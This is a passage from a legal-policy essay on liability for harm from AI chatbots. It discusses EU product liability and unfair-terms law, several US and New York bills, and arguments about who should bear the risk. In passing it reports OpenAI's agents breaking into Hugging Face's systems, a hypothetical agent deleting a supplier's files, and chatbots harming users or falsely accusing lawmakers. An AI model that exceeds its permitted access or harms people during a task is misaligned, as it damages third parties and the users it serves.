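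The same distinctions would apply to methotrexate. A chatbot's provider would have a good defence if the chatbot accurately quoted a mistaken web page, but not if it generated the daily dose itself. A chatbot that searches the web often does both, so the claimant would need to know where the dosing advice came from.

The institute's reading fits the Directive better. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the software runs, whereas an e-book has the same contents for every reader, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". But the institute's earlier proposals influenced the Directive, so its report is informed but not neutral. Bertuzzi offers a different reply to the companies, arguing that *Krone* concerned a finished product, whereas an AI model may be a component or a related service, like traffic data in a navigation system. This argument is strongest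 when a company builds someone else's model into its own product.

*Krone* is less of an obstacle for the teacher in Cologne. She complains about how the chatbot behaved over six months, not about one false fact, and that behaviour is hard to describe as information.

### When a company can still try to exclude liability

People whose claims fall outside the Directive can still sue under national contract or negligence law. Article 15 does not cover those claims, but under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. Article 3(1) of the 1993 directive defines a term as unfair if the parties did not individually negotiate it and, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment.

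An annex lists terms that may be unfair, starting with those that exclude or limit a company's liability for a consumer's death or injury. So even if a court treated the methotrexate answer as information, an "as is" clause would probably not defeat a negligence claim. The woman would still have to prove that the company had been careless.

Clauses about financial loss are less certain to fail. The next entry covers terms that "inappropriately" limit a consumer's rights when the company performs its contract badly, and what counts as inappropriate is arguable. Pandit and colleagues apply this entry to chatbot terms that promise no particular quality. This stretches the entry a little, because failing to promise something is not the same as taking away a right. A cap on damages for poor performance would be a better example. Their criticism of DeepSeek is stronger, since its terms applied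 only Chinese law wherever the consumer lived.

Suppose the inventor in Munich lost €40,000 and the terms capped his claim at a year's fees of €240. If the court found the cap unfair, it would have to disregard the cap. It could not substitute a more reasonable cap of €5,000, because the Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national courts may not rewrite unfair terms. Otherwise companies would risk little by including unfair terms. Even without the cap, the inventor would still need a valid claim for breach of contract or negligence.

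A user-judgement disclaimer is harder to attack in this way because the sentence "output may be wrong" does not exclude liability. A company could argue that the disclaimer describes what the customer is buying, and the 1993 directive exempts the main subject of a contract from the fairness test if the wording is plain. The company could then still use the disclaimer as evidence that the inventor should have checked the chatbot's praise with someone else.

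### Germany is ready and Austria is not

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the new product liability rules into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the act that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

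Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, thinks the new liability rules matter more to small software firms than the AI Act does.

The delay could also matter to injured users, because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. If the teacher lived in Graz instead of Cologne and Austria still had no new law, she could not sue the company directly under Article 15. She would have to rely on the existing Austrian act, which implements the 1985 directive and does not mention software. The court would have to interpret it in line with the new Directive as far as the act's wording allowed. If that failed, she might be able to claim compensation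 from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on a company's fault. It would have given claimants easier access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

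A year later, on 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that the other side seemed to be living on a different planet.

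Both arguments overlook that the new Product Liability Directive already treats software much like van Sparrentak's charger, at least when the software injures someone. Kokalari's rulebook, by contrast, provides no compensation.

Van Sparrentak has a stronger case that a new liability act should cover testing and development. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. The directive may also not cover harm from a system that is still in testing, because the developer has not yet put it on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

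Reviving the 2022 proposal would fill only some of these gaps. It dealt mainly with evidence and contained no equivalent of Article 15. A business that lost money through an AI agent might find it easier to prove negligence, but its contract could still cap the damages at a year's fees.

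## Bills that would void these clauses and bills that would strengthen them

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15, the EU's ban on excluding a manufacturer's liability, but a Senate bill contains a similar ban. Other American proposals would instead protect AI companies when a professional uses their software or a customer misuses it. Of the liability measures compared here, only California's AB 316, the narrowest, has become law.

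### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, which would largely end the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. Section 201 would ban and make unenforceable any company terms that waive a right, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the Act covers.

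This wording would void waivers and the $100 caps, and probably arbitration clauses too, since they rule out a court and a jury. The word "unreasonably" would still allow some limits. For example, a court might enforce a $5 million cap that a hospital group had negotiated with its supplier.

Section 201 would make the most difference to people who lose only money. State law usually limits them to claims under their contracts, but the Act's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. The man who spent $40,000 on an invention because ChatGPT praised it would no longer face a $240 limit on damages, though he would still have to prove that a defect or a lack of care caused his loss.

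User-judgement disclaimers would still serve as warnings. The Act defines an adequate warning as one that gives an ordinary user sufficient information about foreseeable risks and safe use. "Output may not always be accurate" would probably not meet that standard. The Act does not address whether a user's own carelessness reduces the damages, so courts would have to decide whether to adopt the states' rules on comparative fault.

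The Raines would be in a stronger position under the Act. OpenAI could not use its terms as a waiver, and a user's breach of those terms would not by itself defeat a strict liability claim, because the Act covers products that are unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A company need not warn about an obvious risk, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. The parents would still have to prove causation. For design claims, they would also generally have to prove a reasonable alternative design, which is a harder test to meet than California's rule in *Barker*, but the Act lets states keep stronger protections.

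The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. The Raines sued in 2025, so they would have to file a new lawsuit to rely on it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that applying the Act retroactively could raise fairness and due process concerns.

Nippon Life, the insurer that sued OpenAI over a customer's many court filings, would probably gain nothing from the Act. Section 301 lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, but not companies, even though the Act's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The mismatch looks like a drafting mistake.

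Users could also become liable. The Act's definition of a deployer, unlike the EU's, includes people who use AI for personal purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system "contrary to its intended use" is liable as if they were the developer. If the developer has not specified an intended use, a court would infer one from the market the developer targets and how it distributes the product. An intended-use clause could therefore help someone sue the user, even though the developer could not use its terms to exclude its own liability.

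The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### New York's chatbot bills

*New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), sponsored by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, changed almost completely between versions. As introduced, it barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice of a profession if a person gave it. Anyone harmed could sue for damages, and a company could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine.

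The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), covers only companies that knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It keeps the rule on notices but drops private lawsuits, so only the attorney general could sue, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez argued that people should be able to seek damages when a chatbot claims to be a doctor or lawyer. The amended text would not give them that right.

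Neither version directly bans user-judgement disclaimers such as "check important info", because the rule covers only a notice that the chatbot is not human. The amended bill would strengthen intended-use clauses, because it excuses a company if the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing the terms of service" or the safeguards. A company could forbid users from asking the chatbot to pretend to be a doctor and then blame those who did. But it would have to show that they acted intentionally, which would be difficult if they had never read the terms.

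If New York law applied, Nippon Life might have recovered its legal costs under the original bill, since it accuses ChatGPT of doing a lawyer's work. Under the amended bill it could not sue, and it mainly complains about ChatGPT's advice and drafting, not that ChatGPT posed as a lawyer. *Raine* fits neither version well. The bill would be more relevant to the Character.AI character that offered mental health advice and claimed to be a real person.

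The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 222-A* (2025), sponsored by Clyde Vanel, is much closer to a ban on liability disclaimers. A company that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative, or otherwise as its agent, could not disclaim liability for false or harmful information that costs a user money, unless it corrected the information and substantially cured the harm within 30 days of notice. The Air Canada chatbot case fits this description well. A company also could not disclaim liability for bodily harm, including self-harm, and the 30-day exception would not apply.

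The bill also makes companies strictly liable in some cases when a child harms himself because of a companion chatbot. Companies must take reasonable steps to find out whether users are minors and block minors from using the chatbot until a parent gives verifiable consent. ChatGPT might count as a companion chatbot because the definition includes systems that use earlier conversations to simulate a relationship. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine lacked parental permission could then work against the company, because OpenAI would be responsible for obtaining that permission.

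This bill would do little to help Nippon Life, because it covers users for financial loss but third parties only for bodily harm.

None of these liability bills has passed. The impersonation bill has been in the Senate Rules Committee since 5 June 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S07263*), the day the legislature adjourned for the year (Newsday, 2026). The Senate counterpart to Vanel's bill went back to committee in January (PolicyRisk, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*). But New York adopted some of that bill's rules for companion chatbots through its 2025 budget, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025).

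In October 2026 New York also banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the attorney general, whom a company's terms do not bind, can enforce the ban from 1 January 2027.

Vanel and Gonzalez also introduced a bill to require accuracy warnings, after Meta's AI falsely reported sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the two of them. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected that it would apply to artistic content and might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. The constitutional objection was serious,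 but the veto also leaves companies free to choose the wording and position of a warning that they may later use in their defence.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section doesn't void any contract term. It expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, which are the issues on which user-judgement disclaimers and intended-use clauses matter most.

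The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence that the bill forbids had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an attempt to use it. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill might exclude all evidence of how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence were still allowed, and the Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

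AB 316 would change little in *Raine*, where OpenAI blames Adam's conduct and denies causation. It would change even less in *Nippon Life*, because that case is in Illinois and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person, which is almost the reverse of claiming that it acted on its own.

AB 316 may matter more for agents that send messages or spend money. Some companies' terms make the user responsible for what these agents do. If an agent wrongly deletes a supplier's files and the supplier sues, AB 316 stops both the developer and the customer who ran the agent from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. Each can still blame the other, because the law does not specify how they should share responsibility.

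### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. It would give developers immunity for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. Her office said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would still have to verify the output and stand behind their advice. In effect, the bill would write the duty to check into law for these professionals.

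To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the system's training, testing and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the system's known failures and appropriate uses; a general accuracy warning would not be enough. If the developer found a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update the documents. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for harm that the delay caused. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

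The definition of a learned professional includes only someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. If a doctor copied a daily methotrexate dose from a chatbot without thinking, the patient could argue that the doctor didn't meet the definition, so the developer had no immunity. The developer might then lose its protection in the cases where the professional was most careless.

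Where the immunity applied, it would override state claims by patients who never accepted the developer's terms. A patient with $3 million in losses whose doctor had $1 million in insurance might be unable to recover the rest from the developer, even if the developer was negligent.

The RISE Act would not affect *Raine*, because Adam was not a professional. It would not protect OpenAI in *Nippon Life* either, because Graciela Dela Torre represented herself. If her lawyer had used ChatGPT to write the same motions, OpenAI could have claimed immunity and left the insurer to pursue the lawyer.

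The bill has no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows no progress beyond the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill too will expire when the current Congress ends.

### Dean Ball's safe harbour

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed much broader protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards, and AI developers could choose to join one and undergo yearly audits. In return, a certified developer would be protected from all tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

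The commission could also revoke an organisation's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient organisation. He also suggests weaker versions of the protection, such as presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar presumption.

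Much would depend on how "misuse" was defined. If it meant any breach of the terms, companies could extend their protection by adding prohibitions. If OpenAI were certified, it would then have a strong defence in *Raine*, and the parents would have to prove something like their allegation that Altman deliberately bypassed safety checks. But Ball is mainly concerned with customers who harm third parties, and a legislature could limit the protection to those cases. The Raines could also argue that ChatGPT's design, rather than Adam's misuse, caused his death.

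*Nippon Life* fits the proposal better because a customer allegedly used ChatGPT to harm somebody else. Certification would probably protect OpenAI from the claims of tortious interference and abuse of process. Ball's plan would not change statutory liability, so the claim under Illinois's licensing statute could survive, and OpenAI would not be protected from the states' consumer protection claims.

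### Could Congress override the states?

The RISE Act would displace state claims within its scope, while the AI LEAD Act would displace only conflicting state laws. The effect of a broader bipartisan House draft from June 2026 is less clear. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. General negligence and product liability law does not target AI, so it would probably survive. New York's rules for companies that operate chatbots might survive too, because they concern use more than development. AB 316 is harder to classify because it covers both development and use.

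In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give developers a duty to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators had not published a text. It was therefore unclear whether the bill would affect an ordinary injury claim or a state law on disclaimers.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the June draft, proposed a separate CLAIM Act in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The proposal is relevant to Nippon Life, which is a third party, but third parties rarely have a waiver to overcome. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and are preparing bills on company liability, among other subjects, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on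 Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). President Trump, who has warned states not to regulate AI, could veto them.

### Who should bear the risk?

One good reason to let companies shift responsibility to users is that users know their own circumstances. A chatbot that recommends ibuprofen has no information about a user's kidney disease unless she mentions it. Economists who study law often want to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most easily, and a user can read a medicine label in ten seconds. This argument is most persuasive when the user is a doctor, who has the patient's records and the training to interpret them. Consumers often know the facts but lack the training to interpret them. Scott Winters, the pastor who sued over ChatGPT's medical advice, knew that he was dizzy but may not have known that a blood clot could be the reason.

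Ball argues mainly from the endless uses of a general tool. Someone defrauded by telephone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers deserve similar treatment. He says foreseeability can't limit their liability much, because almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable. But ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas a phone company doesn't write what its callers say. Liability also has limits besides foreseeability, since a claimant must usually prove a defect or carelessness. Ball's argument is stronger when a professional adapts a general chatbot to an unusual task than when consumers ask about health, homework or distress, because those questions are so common that a company can plan for them.

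Liability might also make companies withdraw useful answers. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice gets 1,000 people to a doctor in time and injures ten. If the company must pay for the injuries but earns nothing extra from the successes, it may decide to stop answering. Ball points out that in the 1980s, fear of lawsuits left vaccine makers and day-care providers struggling to get insurance. This argument, unlike the previous two, is stronger for consumers than for professionals. A doctor who loses the chatbot still has textbooks and colleagues, while a patient without insurance may have nobody else to ask. New York's original ban on substantive advice could have had this effect. A law that held companies liable only for careless or defective design would make this less likely, because a company could improve its answers instead of withdrawing them.

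Pandit and colleagues object that companies, not users, control the design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that immunity removes a reason for companies to take care, and a clause that leaves the user with the loss can have the same effect. Professional users have somewhat more influence, because a hospital can compare suppliers, demand test results and negotiate a contract. But the hospital can't retrain the model, so the company should probably still be responsible for defects it could have fixed.

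Companies also see patterns that no single user can. A doctor who gets one wrong dose from an AI tool may dismiss it as a fluke, while the company may have 500 similar complaints. Professional training does little to help doctors see these patterns, so the RISE Act's 30-day rule matters. The rule would be stronger if it also required the company to fix the failure, because disclosure alone leaves doctors to catch every recurrence.

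Neither doctors nor patients can inspect a model to see why it gave an answer. A doctor can often judge the answer itself, and that may be enough. But she can't judge it reliably when the software detects something in a scan that she can't see, or when she has 200 summaries to check in a morning. A consumer who asks because she doesn't know the answer usually can't judge it either.

Finally, companies can spread the cost. If injured users received $10 million a year, a service with 50 million subscribers would need 20 cents a year from each. Ball notes that only about half of the money in tort cases reaches victims, so it might need 40 cents. That is still far easier to bear than one person losing $1 million. The argument is weaker for professionals, who can buy insurance and pass the premiums on to their clients. But a client whose lawyer or doctor has too little insurance would still need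 someone else to sue.
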